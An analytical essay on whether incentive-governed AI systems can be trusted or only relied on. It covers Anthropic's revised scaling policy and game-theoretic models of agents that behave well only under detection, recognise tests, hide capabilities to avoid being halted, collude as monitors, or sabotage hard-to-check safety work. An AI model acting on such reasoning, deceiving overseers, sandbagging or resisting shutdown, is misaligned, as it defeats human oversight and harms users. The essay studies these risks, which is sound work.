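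Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that pledge. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, but the more demanding safeguards are mostly recommendations to the industry. An appendix keeps some conditional promises. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay its work as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained or it loses its lead. It will also delay if every competitor that has or will soon have such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's own are weaker. The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still lists this appendix.

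Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an executive's blunter remark to TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also says that governments have moved slowly, that tests often cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that one company may be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone.

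The main reason depends heavily on whether a pause by Anthropic would change what others do, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that Anthropic's work adds 2 points to the risk of a catastrophe and a rival's adds 5, so the total risk is 7 if both continue. If Anthropic paused alone, the rival would take the lead and add 8. But if there is a probability *p* that the rival would pause too, reducing the risk to zero, the expected risk from pausing is 8(1 − *p*), which is below 7 when *p* is more than 1/8. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, think a pause could have influenced others, because a costly pause is a more believable warning than a published report. They accept, however, that the collective action problem is real.

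Even if a company has a good reason to drop a pledge, the question remains whether people could rightly trust it to keep that pledge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to change course. He also quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who once rebuked a critic for missing the policy's "very clear" conditions for a pause. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that they would never change.

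On Hawley's account, the question is what the company had committed itself to do. It had always kept the right to revise the policy. Under the second version, Anthropic might also lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, though it would then admit the danger and press the American government to regulate. Read strictly, the commitment was therefore conditional from early on. But Hawley allowed for implicit commitments, and a company can acquire one by letting people believe in it. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding pledge and did not correct it. If a man offers to drive someone to the airport and mentions a week later that he had reserved the right to change his mind, he has not quite broken his word, but his passenger may have relied on the offer and cancelled a taxi.

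He has at least told her before the day of the flight. Anthropic likewise withdrew its pledge before it had to choose between pausing and going on without adequate safeguards, and Mowshowitz thanks it for saying so in advance. Habryka goes further and argues that the policy was unworkable, and that the company was right to abandon it and should never have published it. This fits well with Hawley's view that trustworthy people are careful about which commitments they make as well as about keeping them. The company's failure may therefore lie mainly in 2023, when it promised more than it could deliver alone.

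Someone who trusted Anthropic in Hardin's way would have asked how long the company had an interest in keeping the pledge. Keeping it helped Anthropic's reputation with cautious employees and customers, but a rival's lead would weigh against doing so. She might have foreseen the revision and felt disappointed at most, not betrayed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, said he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy. He did not feel betrayed because he had expected it to fail. This agrees with Baier's view that betrayal requires earlier trust, but Kelsall could explain it equally well, since Yudkowsky had not relied on the pledge either.

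Baier would ask whether the company still cares about the people its models could harm. It says that it dropped the pledge for their sake, and if that is true, its good will is intact. Mowshowitz writes that outsiders can now only decide whether to trust the leadership's judgement. He overstates the change, since some promises remain, but the public does have to rely more on the company's motives and less on its word. Jones would ask whether the company gave weight to the fact that people were counting on the pledge. Its announcement discusses competitors, governments and the science of testing, but does not mention the people who were counting on the pledge.

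The case also bears on Hawley's doubt about groups. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. Critics still say Anthropic broke them, which suggests they had trusted the company rather than particular people. Yet Habryka also blames individual employees who helped draft the policy and benefited from its good reputation, as Hawley would expect.

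Instead of the pledge, Anthropic now promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it will grade itself on. In terms of Bennett's factory, it is asking the neighbours to take its word less often and read its figures instead. Williams and Freund welcome the reports, but point out that the company still decides what to leave out and is required to call in outside reviewers only in narrow circumstances. They disliked the revision at first but later came to view it more favourably, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for a long period and doing so does the company real harm.

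## What the dispute changes for AI systems governed by incentives

A company can reward its AI systems for good behaviour, penalise them for bad behaviour and monitor what they do. An AI system whose good behaviour depends on such measures is incentive-constrained. It resembles Hardin's supplier, who deals honestly out of self-interest, only if it takes consequences into account when it acts. The word "incentives" can also refer to the rewards that shaped a system during training, but those alone do not make it like the supplier.

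### Training rewards and later consequences

During training, engineers give a system many tasks, score its attempts, and adjust its internal settings so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. This can work even if the system has no information about the score. Once the system is in use, the company may restrict or replace it if someone catches it misbehaving. That prospect can change what the system does on a particular occasion only if the system takes it into account.

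*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock 2023) describes two ways of understanding a reward in game theory. Players may reason about the reward and choose the strategy they expect to earn them the most. Or the reward may determine which strategies survive, in which case the players need not reason.

People can be honest for reasons other than the advantages that led honesty to evolve. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the standard explanation of why people sometimes keep promises when they could cheat unnoticed. Our ancestors dealt with the same people repeatedly, so they benefited from a reputation for keeping their word. But natural selection could more easily produce a general distaste for cheating than a tendency to keep promises only when reputation was at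 stake. So a woman who finds a wallet on an empty street may return it without calculating whether she will benefit.

A system trained with rewards may be no more strategic than a person raised with them. Whether training will happen to produce anything like human honour is a separate question, and the supplement doubts that it will. Hardin's trustee, by contrast, considers what he stands to lose now. A deployed system that weighs penalties resembles him only partly. If it behaves well because someone might catch it, it is more like a supplier who fears the inspector than one who wants his customer to return.

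Training rewards can also produce a system that pursues approval. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that an agent which learns what its supervisor accepts "has learned the supervisor, not the task". Suppose a programmer scores a coding agent by reading its summaries. When she can't check the code, an agent that fixes the fault gets the same score as one that falsely claims, in a convincing summary, to have fixed it. We therefore can't tell which kind of agent engineers have produced just from knowing that they trained it with rewards.

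### A shortcut worth ten

Suppose an agent can take a shortcut that harms its user. The shortcut is worth 10 to the agent and costs it 100 if someone detects it. If the chance of detection is *p*, taking the shortcut is worth

10 − 100*p*,

so the agent does at least as well by complying when *p* is at least 0.1. Another agent faces the same payoffs but also cares about the user, and counts the harm to her as a loss of 15. (These numbers describe how the agents choose. They need not measure anything that is good or bad for them.)

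| Chance of detection | Value of the shortcut to the calculating agent | Value of the shortcut to the caring agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, in testing | −40 | −55 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −15 |
| 0.05, in use | 5 | −10 |
| 0 | 10 | −5 |

The calculating agent and the caring agent both comply in every test. Testers who began by thinking they were equally likely to have either one should therefore still think so after a thousand clean tests. In use, however, only the calculating agent takes the shortcut.

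Even the caring agent would take the shortcut if it were worth 20 and nobody was watching, because it counts the user's loss as only 15. The calculating agent can look reliable for a long time and then fail when much more is at stake. With a detection chance of 0.5, it turns down every shortcut worth less than 50 but takes one worth 1,000. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar strategy it calls "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust over many dealings and defects when the stakes are highest.

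An operator who knows the numbers can correct the calculating agent's behaviour. She can double the inspections, so that the chance of detection in use rises to 0.1, or double the penalty to 200, so that a chance of 0.05 is enough. But the agent responds to its own estimate of the chance. If she inspects one job in five but the agent estimates one in twenty, her inspections will catch a good deal of misconduct without deterring any.

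Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, finds a similar threshold in a model where no agent has to estimate anything. Many variants of an AI system compete, and those that keep more resources spread faster. Aligned variants, which give weight to human welfare, leave people a share *x* of the resources. Misaligned variants leave people nothing, but monitors catch them with probability *q* and remove a fraction *s* of what they hold. Misaligned variants spread whenever *sq* is less than *x*. If *x* is 0.2 and monitors remove half of what a misaligned variant holds, they must catch at least 40 per cent of misaligned variants to stop them from spreading. Like training rewards, the penalty works by changing which variants exist.

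The threshold is harder to maintain if the monitors are AI systems from the same population. Suppose the monitors would catch 80 per cent of misaligned variants if all the monitors were aligned, and that this rate falls in proportion to the misaligned share of the population. In Mohseni's model, misaligned variants then die out if they make up less than half the population and take over if they make up more.

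### Systems that recognise tests

The calculating agent can pass every test and still misbehave in use only if it can tell tests from use, or at least estimates a higher chance of detection in tests. Researchers have some evidence that current models can sometimes recognise tests. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, trained models to avoid covert misconduct, and the models then engaged in much less of it. But the models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised a test, and they behaved better when they had. The researchers could not rule out that recognising tests explained part of the improvement.

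*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) cites the same study as preliminary evidence that models sometimes scheme, or covertly pursue goals their developers do not want, even when nobody has given them such a goal. The situations were artificial, so the study is little evidence of how often models scheme in ordinary use. The models' better behaviour under observation does mean that test results may overstate how well a system will behave when it sees no sign of a test. It does not prove that a system has no concern for anyone. Most drivers slow down when they see a police car, including those who would never knowingly endanger a child.

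Good will would not necessarily solve this problem. Mohseni considers a case in which people would halt any AI system they knew to be highly capable. Such a system does better by appearing less capable, whatever its aims, provided that it puts some value on continuing. Let that value be *V*, and let *h* be the chance that an evaluation exposes the concealment. If highly capable systems are not too common, they will all hide their abilities whenever the loss from hiding is less than (1 − *h*)*V*. With *V* at 50 and *h* at 0.4, they will hide if that loss is below 30. A system that aimed to go on curing diseases would have the same reason to hide as one that aimed to gain power. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

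Testers can check an agent's explanations as well as its behaviour. Lumbroso suggests asking whether someone could predict, from an agent's recorded reasons, what it would do if the circumstances changed. Suppose a coding agent keeps the newer of two versions of a file and reports that it rejected the older one because it used a function the team had removed. A tester can move that function to the newer version and see whether the agent now keeps the older one. If it doesn't, the stated reason did not guide its choice. Passing this test shows that an agent's explanations match its conduct in the cases the tester has tried, but a calculating agent could also pass whenever it has nothing to lose by explaining itself honestly. Lumbroso doesn't claim to discover what the agent "really" computed.

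### What incentives can do that good will cannot

An operator can inspect and change the incentives she has set. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) recommends this approach for groups of AI agents. In a principal-agent problem, one party acts for another and knows things the other does not. Economists respond by designing rules that make it in the agent's interest to do what the principal wants. An operator who finds that her agents cut corners can check more of their work, but she has no comparable way to increase their good will.

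Good will is also hard to verify, since a system can produce kind words without it, and a system that has good will may still be incompetent. Suppose one medical assistant wants only the patient's recovery but confuses milligrams with micrograms, while another calculates doses correctly only because a pharmacist checks one in five. The patient is much safer with the second. Baier and Jones would not deny this, but it shows that good will alone does little for the patient.

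Yet incentives are harder to inspect than they look. The operator can read the rule that says a system will be replaced if it cheats, but she can't read how much replacement matters to that system. She can usually assume that human employees want to keep their jobs. With an AI system, she has to find out what it aims at, which may be as hard as finding out whether it wishes anyone well. The penalty can still be useful if she sees behaviour improve when she increases it, but she will have seen this only at the penalties and detection rates she has tried.

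### Rights, contracts and deals

Some writers want AI systems to have something to gain from cooperation, not just something to lose from misconduct. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law should let highly capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as companies can. They are concerned with systems that are powerful enough to be dangerous and have goals that conflict with ours. Under present law, such a system is its owner's property, and the owner can switch it off or alter its goals. This gives both the system and people a reason to strike first.

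Salib and Goldstein represent this with invented payoffs. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would get more if neither attacked than if both did.

A contract not to attack would not help, because there might be no court left to enforce it after an attack. But courts could enforce small contracts. People might give an AI system computing power in return for a vaccine, then trade again the following month. If each trade brings each side 3, after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. An attack would end the trading, so both sides have a reason not to attack.

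This resembles the supplier's reason for honesty and has the same weakness. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of giving less weight to later gains, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each trade counts for *d* times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which reaches 5,000 only if *d* is at least 0.9994. At 0.999, the series is worth 3,000, so no number of trades would be enough. Their numbers are only illustrative, and real trades might bring far larger gains, but patience still matters more to their argument than they suggest.

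In the game with contracts, peace and mutual attack are both stable outcomes. A side that expects an attack does better to attack too. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights would help by signalling that people intend to cooperate, and that repeated contracts could "build long-run trust".

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes deals that could be made without first granting AI systems new rights. It imagines an AI system in 2028 that wants power but has no realistic way to take it. Like the calculating agent discussed earlier, the system does what its developers ask most of the time because its opportunities to disobey are not worth the risk of getting caught. It secretly sabotages work that people find hard to check, such as some safety research.

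Developers could offer to pay the system for revealing its aims, reporting security weaknesses and doing honest safety work. They would give the money to a foundation whose trustees represent the system's interests, but hold most of it back until people could judge whether the system had kept its side of the deal. The offer is most attractive to a system that expects more capable ones to replace it soon. Suppose it values control of the future at 100 and has a 1 per cent chance of getting it. A payment worth 5 is then better than rebellion if the system thinks people are more than 20 per cent likely to pay. If its chance of control were 30 per cent, even a guaranteed payment of 5 would not be enough.

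People therefore have to make their own promises believable. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that people routinely lie to AI systems in tests, and that developers control much of what a system sees. A system might reasonably mistake a genuine offer for another test. Hiding a test makes its results more informative but makes later offers harder to believe. Forethought supports a published policy stating when a company intends to be honest with its models.

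*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a young AI system might promise to share the future with people if they let it grow more powerful, but would have no reason to share once they could no longer punish it. Some systems might be sincere, but people cannot tell which. The book's supplement compares this to being offered a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so the buyer should accept only if the chance that it works is above 80 per cent. Dishonest sellers are also good at spotting buyers who can't tell whether a car works.

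That is a strong argument against giving a system power now in return for benefits later. It applies less strongly to Redwood Research's proposal, in which people make most of the payment after checking the work. The supplement also concedes that weaker systems may keep deals. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* avoids more of the difficulty by favoring deals that both sides can complete and verify soon.

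### If the bargains worked

If these arrangements succeed and AI systems keep their agreements for years, whether people could trust them would depend, on Hardin's account, on the bargain. A system that hopes to sell its customers another vaccine has a reason to tell them about a side effect that the contract doesn't mention, just as the supplier had a reason to call about the storm. If the system has interests at all, and attends to its customers' interests because it values future trade, it meets Hardin's conditions.

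Relying on the system in Redwood Research's proposal would probably be strategic reliance even by Hardin's standards. The proposed deal gives the system "equity in a future where humans are in control", which puts it in the position of managers paid in shares, whose interests merely coincide with other people's. The system gains if people stay in control, but it need not care about any particular person or want further dealings with anyone.

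Baier would call both cases strategic reliance, because neither system has to wish anybody well. On Hawley's account, however, the reform that Salib and Goldstein recommend might supply the commitments that present systems seem to lack, because a system that can sign contracts and be sued for breaking them has commitments of its own, at least in law. Someone who thinks that commitments require moral responsibility will reply that a court can hold a system to a contract even if the system can't morally owe anyone anything. *Honorable AI* explores a plan that comes closer to trust on most of these accounts, because it depends on an AI system that would keep its promises even in extreme situations.

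Salib and Goldstein do not need to choose between these accounts. They write that, for their purposes, it doesn't matter whether AI systems are conscious: "All that matters is how they behave." Considering only behavior is reasonable while the incentives last. They think the incentives would last a long time, because even a system better than people at every task could gain by leaving its less valuable work to them. But they accept that an arbitrarily powerful system would gain nothing from trade and risk nothing in a war.

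Mohseni thinks this limit deserves more attention, and distinguishes benefits people get through exchange from benefits they get because an AI system cares about them. Exchange can leave people as well off as they were before AI only if the system loses enough without them. Suppose people need a quarter of all resources to be that well off. If the system would lose 30 per cent of its output without their help, and they could destroy another 10 per cent in a conflict, their leverage is 40 per cent, which makes an agreement to leave them a quarter possible. If those figures fall to 8 and 2 per cent, their leverage is only 10 per cent, and a system that does not care about them will not leave them a quarter. Mohseni compares this to what happened to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell sharply once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

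After that point, care has to do all the work, and in Mohseni's model a little is not enough. Let *a* be the weight that the system gives to human welfare, from 0 to 1, with the rest going to its own goal. Let *k* be how much of its goal it can achieve with all the resources. If people still need a quarter and the system no longer needs them at all, then *a* must be at least

0.25*k* / (0.25*k* + 0.63).

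This is 0.28 when *k* is 1, 0.80 when *k* is 10 and 0.98 when *k* is 100. Mohseni warns that the particular values depend on the choice of units. The tendency towards 1 also depends on the assumption that the system's appetite for resources keeps growing faster than people's needs shrink. If its goals are easily satisfied, much less care is enough.

The calculations show why someone might want to know, while AI systems still gain from trade, whether those systems would treat people well without that gain. They do not settle whether exchange counts as trust.

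### Where the label makes a difference

Whether someone trusts an AI system or only relies on it strategically affects whom they blame when it serves them badly, and for what. Suppose a travel assistant books a woman into a bad hotel because the hotel pays it a commission and the company that runs the assistant rarely checks its bookings. If she relied on it strategically, she misjudged its incentives. She may be angry with the company, which chose how often to check, but she has no more reason to feel betrayed by the assistant than by a faulty map. If she trusted the assistant, and it is the kind of thing people can trust, she can blame the assistant itself for the booking.

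It also affects what she expected in the first place. A company that calls its assistant trustworthy encourages customers to think that it will treat them well even when nobody is checking. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) reports that critics regard talk of trustworthy AI as a marketing ploy, and concludes that such talk encourages people to think of AI systems as human. A system that converses with people is easier to mistake for a friend than a car is. A company that knows its assistant behaves well only under inspection would inform customers better by telling them how many bookings it inspects.

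Sometimes the troubling incentive is the company's. Paaßen and colleagues imagine a health insurer that uses an AI system to predict illness and set premiums. Independent agencies have certified the system, but the insurer makes more money when the system overestimates risk. Paaßen and colleagues think a customer may justifiably distrust the system even if its estimates turn out to be fair. Changing the system's own incentives would not address her worry, because the insurer would still profit from overestimates.

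The label "trustworthy" matters most in situations that nobody has tested. Paaßen and colleagues think it can be appropriate to trust a system with the tasks it was trained for and distrust it with others. A user who relies on incentives should be at least as cautious. If the travel assistant gains access to her bank account, she should ask who monitors payments, since the checks on hotel bookings may not cover them. Someone who believes that the assistant cares about her will expect it to be careful with her money as well. Calling the assistant trustworthy doesn't change how it will behave, but it may lead her to assume good conduct where she has no evidence of it.

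### Where it makes none

How much to monitor an AI system depends on how often it goes wrong, how much harm it does and what inspection costs, whatever the system's motives or character. Suppose 1 in 100 of an assistant's bookings causes a loss of 500, and inspecting a booking costs 2 and prevents 80 per cent of such losses. Each inspection then saves 0.01 × 0.8 × 500 = 4 on average, so it is worth doing. If only 1 booking in 1,000 causes such a loss, an inspection saves 0.4 on average, which is less than it costs.

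The cause of the errors affects what inspection achieves. More frequent checks can deter a calculating agent, but with a well-meaning one they can only catch mistakes. Checking people may also do damage, as experiments on sanctions have found, but AI systems may not react in the same way. An operator can take account of this by asking why errors occur, without deciding whether she trusts the system. Like Kelsall's regulator, she may inspect even the systems she trusts.

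Liability does not depend on the distinction either, since a court can order a travel company to compensate the woman without deciding whether she trusted its assistant or merely relied on it. Judges already order companies to pay damages without asking whether those companies have good will. If legislators gave AI systems similar rights and duties, as Salib and Goldstein recommend, they would have to decide when the system pays and when its developer does. They could base that decision on who could have prevented the harm and who has the money to pay for it.

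### Is the dispute only about a word?

A dispute is verbal if the two sides agree about the facts and differ only over how to describe them. The philosopher David Chalmers recommends testing for this by giving up the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Hardin and Baier could both accept the table of payoffs for the calculating agent, and agree that it complies when the chance of detection is at least 0.1, that it has no concern for the user, and that the user should not leave it unsupervised. If Hardin then called some reliance on incentives "trust" and Baier called it "reliance", the choice of word would not change what an engineer should do.

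AI researchers' usage supports this view. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses "betrayal" for a purely strategic change of behaviour. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says that an AI system can become "more trustworthy" by being credibly committed to erasing private information, a commitment much like the supplier's deposit. Readers are unlikely to conclude that either system has warm feelings. One could simply write "trust" with a subscript for each meaning.

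But some disagreement remains even when people stop using the word "trust". Two people can know everything about why the travel assistant chose the hotel and still disagree about whether the assistant wronged the woman or only the company did. One may think that wronging someone requires a capacity for good will, while the other thinks that a commitment is enough. Neither misunderstands English, so Chalmers's test shows that the dispute about trust is partly about what people can demand of one another, and perhaps of AI systems.

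The word "trustworthy" also influences people who will never see the table. Engineers can replace it with a detection rate and a penalty, but a customer choosing an assistant usually cannot. She hears that she can trust the assistant and leaves her bank details with it. The label would do little harm if the public took it to mean only "well behaved at the current level of inspection", but most people probably take it to mean more. A regulator that certifies assistants as trustworthy would have to decide whether they must behave well when the chance of detection is 0.5 or also when it is zero, and should tell customers which standard it used.
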